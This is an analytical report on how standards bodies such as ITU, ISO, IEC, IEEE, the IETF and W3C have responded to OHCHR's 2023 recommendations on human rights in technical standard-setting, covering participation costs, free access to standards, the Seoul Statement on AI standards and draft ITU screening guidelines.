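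Time is the larger barrier, because even meetings open to everyone can be practical only for organisations that can pay people to follow them. In the 2025 survey, regular participants spent a median of six hours a week on IETF work, which is 312 hours a year, or nearly eight full-time weeks. A company can treat that as part of an engineer's job, but a charity with four staff would have to give up other work. The IETF's mailing lists carried 143,903 messages in 2025, about 394 a day, and every group in the survey named reading time as its most common obstacle.

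The Public Interest Technology Group, an informal network of technologists and advocates, runs a travel fund for under-represented people that also covers ITU and ICANN meetings. Such funds help with one trip at a time, but Iwanska warns that influencing an IETF standard often takes years. IETF meetings usually rotate between Europe, North America and Asia, so participants from Africa and Latin America nearly always face a long journey and often a visa application.

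Mentoring can make the first meeting less confusing. The IETF matches newcomers with experienced guides, taking account of language, region and interests. But mentoring does not shorten the procedure, and newcomers in the survey gave very poor ratings to the complexity of the IETF's processes and the time needed to read documents.

Codes of conduct need enforcement, and OHCHR wants ombudspersons who can investigate complaints and punish abuse. The IETF has an ombudsteam, but bad behaviour and weak moderation were still among the main themes in the survey's open comments. Only 241 people left comments, and people with a grievance are more likely to leave one, so the comments do not measure how common the problem is. Regular participants also gave high scores for being able to share their views (4.55) and for having their contributions valued (4.28).

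Public consultation is cheaper for outsiders than membership, but OHCHR found that many consultations were little known and some had unrealistic deadlines. A committee can also collect comments and ignore them. Outsiders would benefit more if committees had to answer each substantial objection in writing, similar to the IETF's requirement to address minority comments.

Participation data can show whether these measures are working, although head counts reveal little about influence. The IETF describes its participants as individuals, not representatives of their employers. Respondents rated that claim lowest of all the statements about working groups, at 3.39, and according to the IETF's published figures, businesses make up between 53% and 64% of its community. A standards body could report who wrote drafts and chaired groups, as well as who attended.

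### Free standards and the sales that pay for them

OHCHR's case for free standards is strongest where a law relies on them. A firm should not have to buy a document to find out how to comply with the law, and someone harmed by a product should be able to check whether it met the rules. Free access also helps researchers and small companies that need to consult many standards.

ISO, IEC and many of their national members sell standards to pay their staff and run committees. They could lose much of that income if the texts were free to download. They might then depend more on governments and large companies, or charge more for participation, which would hurt the groups OHCHR wants to include. But most of the experts who write the standards are paid by their employers, not from sales.

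The IETF gives its standards away and relies on meeting fees, sponsors and donors for funding. It lists Google, Huawei and Intel among the donors to its endowment. Someone still has to pay for free standards, and large companies may gain goodwill or influence by doing so. IEEE gives away some of its standards on AI ethics but sells most of the others.

In the EU, the dispute reached the Court of Justice. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

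On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosure.

The judgment concerned requests for documents held by the Commission. It did not make all standards free, and the court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. Later in 2024, ISO and IEC took the Commission to the General Court to challenge its release of standards containing their material. The case matters a lot to both organisations because many European standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts.

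The court's reasoning should also apply to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. An outsider could ask the Commission for the text and check what the standard requires of high-risk AI systems. But the judgment gives no general right to see the drafts and minutes of CEN and CENELEC, which an outsider would need to influence the next standard.

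## What the standards bodies have done since

A standards body can answer OHCHR with a public statement, a written procedure, or a standard that it changed because the procedure found a problem. A changed standard is the best evidence of OHCHR's influence, because statements take little effort and committees can ignore procedures. Some bodies were working on human rights long before June 2023, and OHCHR praised several of these efforts in its report, so they cannot count as results of it.

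Much of the evidence comes from ITU's *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025). ITU staff compiled it from other bodies' documents and interviews with their employees, so it largely reflects how those bodies describe themselves. It records plenty of activity, but no point-by-point answer to paragraph 70 of the 2023 report.

### ITU

Before OHCHR published its reports, 54 ITU member states had called for a human rights-based approach to standard-setting, including at ITU itself. OHCHR noted that they did so around the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states set ITU's direction for four years. The 54 states made up 28% of the membership, a small share in an organisation that adopts standards by consensus.

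On 30 June 2023 Czechia sent OHCHR's report to the ITU Council, which governs ITU between plenipotentiary conferences. Czechia sent it "for information", so the Council had nothing to decide.

ITU's standardisation assembly met in New Delhi in October 2024. The assembly decides the structure and working methods of the study groups, according to Global Partners Digital's *Navigating Human Rights in the Digital Environment* (2024), so it could have made a human rights check part of their routine. It seems not to have, since a year later ITU (2025) found no formal process for considering human rights in the study groups.

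The current work began in May 2025, when European states submitted a paper (listed in ITU 2025) to the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), which advises on how the study groups operate. TSAG asked ITU's standardisation director to continue working on human rights, but only within the existing budget and mandate.

One result was a survey that ITU designed with OHCHR. ITU approached about 120 study group leaders and staff in September 2025, and 55 responded, 13 of them from its own secretariat. Of those who answered the question, 84% considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work, but only 33% knew of any process, guidance or internal discussion for dealing with them. Asked what would help, 79% chose examples from other standards bodies, but only 10% chose accountability mechanisms.

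According to one anonymous respondent, human rights specialists objected to the language of X.1451, a standard China had proposed in ITU's security group. They accepted that China had no bad intention and asked it to rewrite the proposal, which it did. The respondent gave no date, so this may have happened before the 2023 report, and it is unclear whether the technical content changed along with the wording. The group had no written procedure either. It relied on specialists whom some governments, such as Britain's, bring to meetings. Those specialists declined to offer general training because they did not think it would work on a larger scale.

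In January 2026, 30 states, including every EU member, joined the EU in proposing a checklist for assessing how ITU standards could affect human rights. According to ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026), some delegations replied that such assessments were a matter for member states or other UN bodies, and that ITU should keep to its technical mandate. Participants also warned about extra work and "political risks". Others supported the checklist, but the meeting reached no agreement. The chair invited the sponsors to return with concrete text or take the matter to the Council or the Plenipotentiary.

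ITU's draft report does not name the objectors. OHCHR's reasoning about member states' duties partly supports their argument. But a government can hardly assess risky drafts without knowing which ones they are, and a shared checklist is an easy way to identify them.

(The same meeting sent all study groups a "checklist for ITU-T deliverables". That one appears to be about running drafting meetings efficiently, so it is not evidence of a human rights check.)

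Some participants suggested starting from the checklist of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Under the model ETSI was preparing in 2025, participants would ask three times whether a standard is likely to affect human rights: when they approve the project, when the draft is mature, and before publication. If so, they should consult an expert. ETSI's board had approved its checklist by January 2026, but nobody had tested it. ITU's staff connect the initiative with expectations in Europe and do not credit OHCHR.

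Work on the ITU proposal continued after its setback. By July 2026 TSAG's group on working methods was discussing draft guidelines, according to OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a presentation to IETF participants. The draft included 15 screening questions and a paragraph on human rights considerations, and it covered three stages: before standardisation begins, once a draft standard is available, and before adoption. This is close to the screening that OHCHR recommended in 2023. OHCHR was collecting comments on the draft. TSAG's next listed meeting starts on 11 January 2027. If TSAG agrees the guidelines, ITU will have a written procedure, though it presumably would not bind the study groups.

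Governments had another chance to act at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supported standards "based on a human-centric and human rights-based approach", and added "in line with the ITU mandate". The objectors in January had based their objections on that mandate.

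The published priorities include international AI standards and the secure, interoperable use of AI. The list in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) does not include human rights, but it is only a summary, and the resolutions may contain human rights language. CircleID reports that 158 of the 179 states present signed the Final Acts, which the public still cannot read.

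ITU has made a smaller change to participation. It revised its guidelines for virtual and hybrid meetings and included advice on accessibility, according to CADE's *ITU updates guidelines for remote participation in standards meetings*. This helps people who already have the right to attend, but a government can still keep a national organisation out.

### ISO and IEC

ISO had published standards that touch on human rights, such as its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, well before OHCHR's report. Those standards do not tell an ISO committee how to check its own drafts for human rights issues.

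ISO and the IEC have been in contact with OHCHR since 2023. ITU found that ISO was working with OHCHR, the Council of Europe and others to align their methods, and that the IEC was considering pilot projects to build human rights into particular standards. ISO also favours a "coalition of the willing", in which interested bodies exchange good practice. Neither ISO nor the IEC had a procedure in place when ITU's staff did their research in autumn 2025.

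National members set the priorities at ISO, so approaches differ from country to country, which is part of the difficulty. Some experts also regard human rights as "too political". ITU's staff think this view usually comes from uncertainty about how to turn a right into an engineering requirement. Training might help with that, but it would do less to persuade a government that believes the work belongs elsewhere.

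A country can also act through its own national body, as OHCHR recommended. OHCHR cites Australia, where the Human Rights Commissioner and the national standards organisation are working on AI standards.

Participation is more formal at CEN and CENELEC. Under a 2012 EU regulation, four organisations representing trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses receive EU funding and have the right to give an opinion on drafts. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also has liaison status with the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The regulation predates OHCHR's report by more than a decade, but it shows that funding outside groups to take part is feasible.

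### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement at a summit on AI standards in Seoul. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) contains the full text, in which the three bodies commit themselves to:

1. incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning the way a technology interacts with people, organisations and its surroundings
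2. "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights", and recognise the importance and universality of both
3. strengthen an inclusive community of different groups that develops and applies AI standards
4. improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI training and skills

Under the second commitment, the three bodies add that standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". This is the strongest human rights wording in the document, but a committee could claim to have followed it after a short discussion. In 2023 OHCHR asked for a human rights policy, due diligence, monitoring and remedy. The three bodies mention none of these. They also set no deadline and do not promise to publish drafts or lower the cost of taking part. Their commitments cover only AI, although much of OHCHR's evidence of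 harm came from internet protocols.

The third commitment comes with a description of international standards processes as "inclusive, collaborative, and consensus-based", but OHCHR had found that people from large companies in a few countries dominated many of them. An organisation that already considers itself inclusive has less reason to change its rules.

The statement puts three of the largest standards bodies on record that human rights matter to their work, which should make it harder to argue that the subject is out of place in a technical committee. But an organisation's leaders can sign such a text without their members' support. ITU's secretariat submitted the statement to the January 2026 TSAG meeting, where delegations argued that the subject was out of place and the checklist failed to win agreement.

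Reactions were friendly. Onoe, ITU's standardisation director, called standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by", according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) welcomed "an important first step" and called for due diligence by governments, companies and standards bodies. It also criticised existing AI standards that refer only to "applicable legal requirements", because people's protection then depends on their national law.

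In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, Deputy Secretary General Berge of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, said the Council was "already putting the Seoul Statement into action". Berge cited the Council's AI treaty and HUDERIA, its method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights. Both date from 2024, before the statement, so they cannot have resulted from it, though standards bodies could borrow from them.

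The draft ITU guidelines are the most concrete related work of 2026. The European states had already proposed action on human rights in May 2025, before the Seoul summit. In its July 2026 presentation, OHCHR listed the statement among recent commitments and gave ETSI and Australia as its examples of good practice. *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation post-event report* (Dávila González, Killeen and colleagues, 2026), to which ITU and OHCHR staff contributed, describes initiatives under way and the work still needed.

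### IEEE, the IETF and W3C

IEEE began *Ethically Aligned Design*, its project on the ethics of autonomous systems, in 2016. OHCHR noted in 2023 that the project's core principle is respect for human rights. The project led to the IEEE 7000 series of standards on matters such as bias, transparency and privacy. IEEE also runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd. ITU describes no procedure by which IEEE assesses its own drafts for harm to human rights, and no direct reply from IEEE to OHCHR.

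The IETF's sister organisation for research has had a group on human rights since 2014. The group published its main analysis of how protocols affect rights, RFC 8280, in 2017 and updated guidelines, RFC 9620, in 2024. Engineers can use these documents to check, for example, whether a design would make censorship easier, but neither is an IETF standard and nobody has to follow them. Every IETF specification must have a section on security, but the IETF has not adopted the same requirement for human rights, though it would be a simple reform.

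IETF engineers sometimes start from a harm to people. For example, they have worked on the problem of unwanted Bluetooth trackers, small tags that help owners find lost keys but also let an abuser follow a partner. Concern for people's safety shaped the technical work, but because the harm was the reason for the project, the case does not show that a routine human rights check would have caught the harm.

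The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical direction of the IETF's work, sent OHCHR a submission in 2023. The board cited encryption standards and RFC 8890, a document on putting internet users' interests first. The submission was evidence for the report, so it came too early to be a reply.

In April 2024, an IETF participant called the finished report "a major milestone" in IETF's *UN Report Calls for New Era for Digital Governance* (2024) and wrote that the Board's submission had directly informed some of the recommendations. The article is not an official IETF response. It is a sympathetic account, as the participant's employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had hosted a session with OHCHR at the start of the process. The participant also took OHCHR to mean that human rights groups would supply expertise so that standards bodies would not have to develop it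 alone. OHCHR did want those groups involved, but it also recommended that standards bodies recruit human rights staff or draw on staff they already have.

W3C's main commitment to human rights also predates OHCHR's report. OHCHR quoted the *Ethical Web Principles* of W3C's architecture group, which wants to put human rights "at the core of the web platform". W3C endorsed the principles as a formal W3C Statement in December 2024, which gives them more authority, but this completed work that began before the report. People active in W3C made a submission to OHCHR in 2023 as input to the report. W3C was also already running the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that OHCHR admired. It is not known to have replied directly to the finished report.

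### OHCHR's follow-up study

OHCHR went back to the standards bodies to find out how its recommendations could work in practice. Its consultations in Seoul, Delhi and London covered business incentives, the involvement of different groups, the role of governments, and the rules and governance of standards bodies. The July 2025 workshop in Geneva was part of this effort. It took place alongside two UN technology conferences, according to the Global Network Initiative's *OHCHR and GNI Workshop on Private Sector Leadership in Human Rights-Aligned Standard-Setting* (2025).

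OHCHR (2025) then opened a draft for public comment, with an online forum and a deadline of 26 August for written feedback. The final version, *Making technical standards work for humanity* (OHCHR, 2025), is dated September. In it, OHCHR proposes four "building blocks" and stresses that each standards body has to adapt them to its own work and mandate. This flexibility is sensible for bodies as different as ITU and the IETF, but it also lets a reluctant body choose the easiest measures. OHCHR set out the contents of each block in its July 2026 presentation.

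OHCHR puts participation first. It wants lasting funding for people who cannot afford to attend, especially those from the Global South, and easier ways to contribute than joining a committee. It also proposes outreach, opportunities for newcomers to learn from one another, and a regular forum on human rights and standards alongside existing UN meetings.

The block on institutional design covers the standards body's own rules, including a policy commitment, training, due diligence and impact assessments. OHCHR also suggests that committees flag projects with human rights implications and label standards, much as organisations mark their work with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A flag could trigger a proper assessment, but a label is riskier, because a committee could label its own standard without assessing anything, and 31% of those who answered the question in ITU's survey liked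 the idea of "human rights branding".

This block also includes a taxonomy that would connect rights with technical choices. According to the Global Network Initiative, some participants in the Geneva workshop thought it would help engineers understand what civil society groups were asking for. They also distinguished performance standards from interoperability standards, which are harder to assess because others build products and protocols on top of them.

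On collaboration, OHCHR recommends long-term research partnerships, new ways of gathering input and better coordination among civil society groups. A small charity could then rely on a colleague at another group to follow a committee it has no time to follow itself.

The last block, aimed largely at governments, treats human rights as a guide to policy. It covers governments' obligations when they designate a national standards body or rely on a standard to fill in the details of a law. OHCHR also asserts here, still without figures, that human rights improve standard-setting and do not slow it down.

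The study gives standards bodies more tools than the 2023 report did. But the building blocks OHCHR lists in the presentation do not include appeals, remedies or the publication of working documents, which are the requests that would most limit a standards body's discretion.

### The responses compared

"Before" in the table means that the work predates OHCHR's 2023 report, and "later" means that it came afterwards without being a direct reply.

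| Body | Commitment | Due diligence | Open documents | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Seoul Statement, for AI only (statement, later) | Draft guidelines with 15 questions (procedure, not yet adopted in July 2026); X.1451 reworded (changed text, undated) | Most finished standards free, drafts mainly for members (practice, before) | New guidelines for remote meetings (procedure, later) |
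| ISO and IEC | Seoul Statement, for AI only (statement, later) | Pilots under consideration in 2025 (no procedure) | No new opening found; both went to court in 2024 over the release of standards containing their material | Promise of a more inclusive community (statement, later) |
| IEEE | *Ethically Aligned Design* (statement, before) | Standards and certification for other people's systems; no check of its own drafts found | Some AI ethics standards free, most others for sale (practice) | Many working groups open to individuals (procedure, before) |
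| IETF | RFC 8890 on the interests of users (statement, before) | Optional human rights guidance (before, updated later); compulsory security section (procedure, before) | Drafts, minutes and mailing lists public (procedure, before) | Open to anyone, with fee waivers for remote attendance (procedure, no link to OHCHR found) |
| W3C | *Ethical Web Principles* (statement, before; endorsed later) | Reviews of privacy, security and accessibility (procedure, before) | Working papers and standards public (procedure, before) | Non-members can contribute (procedure, before) |
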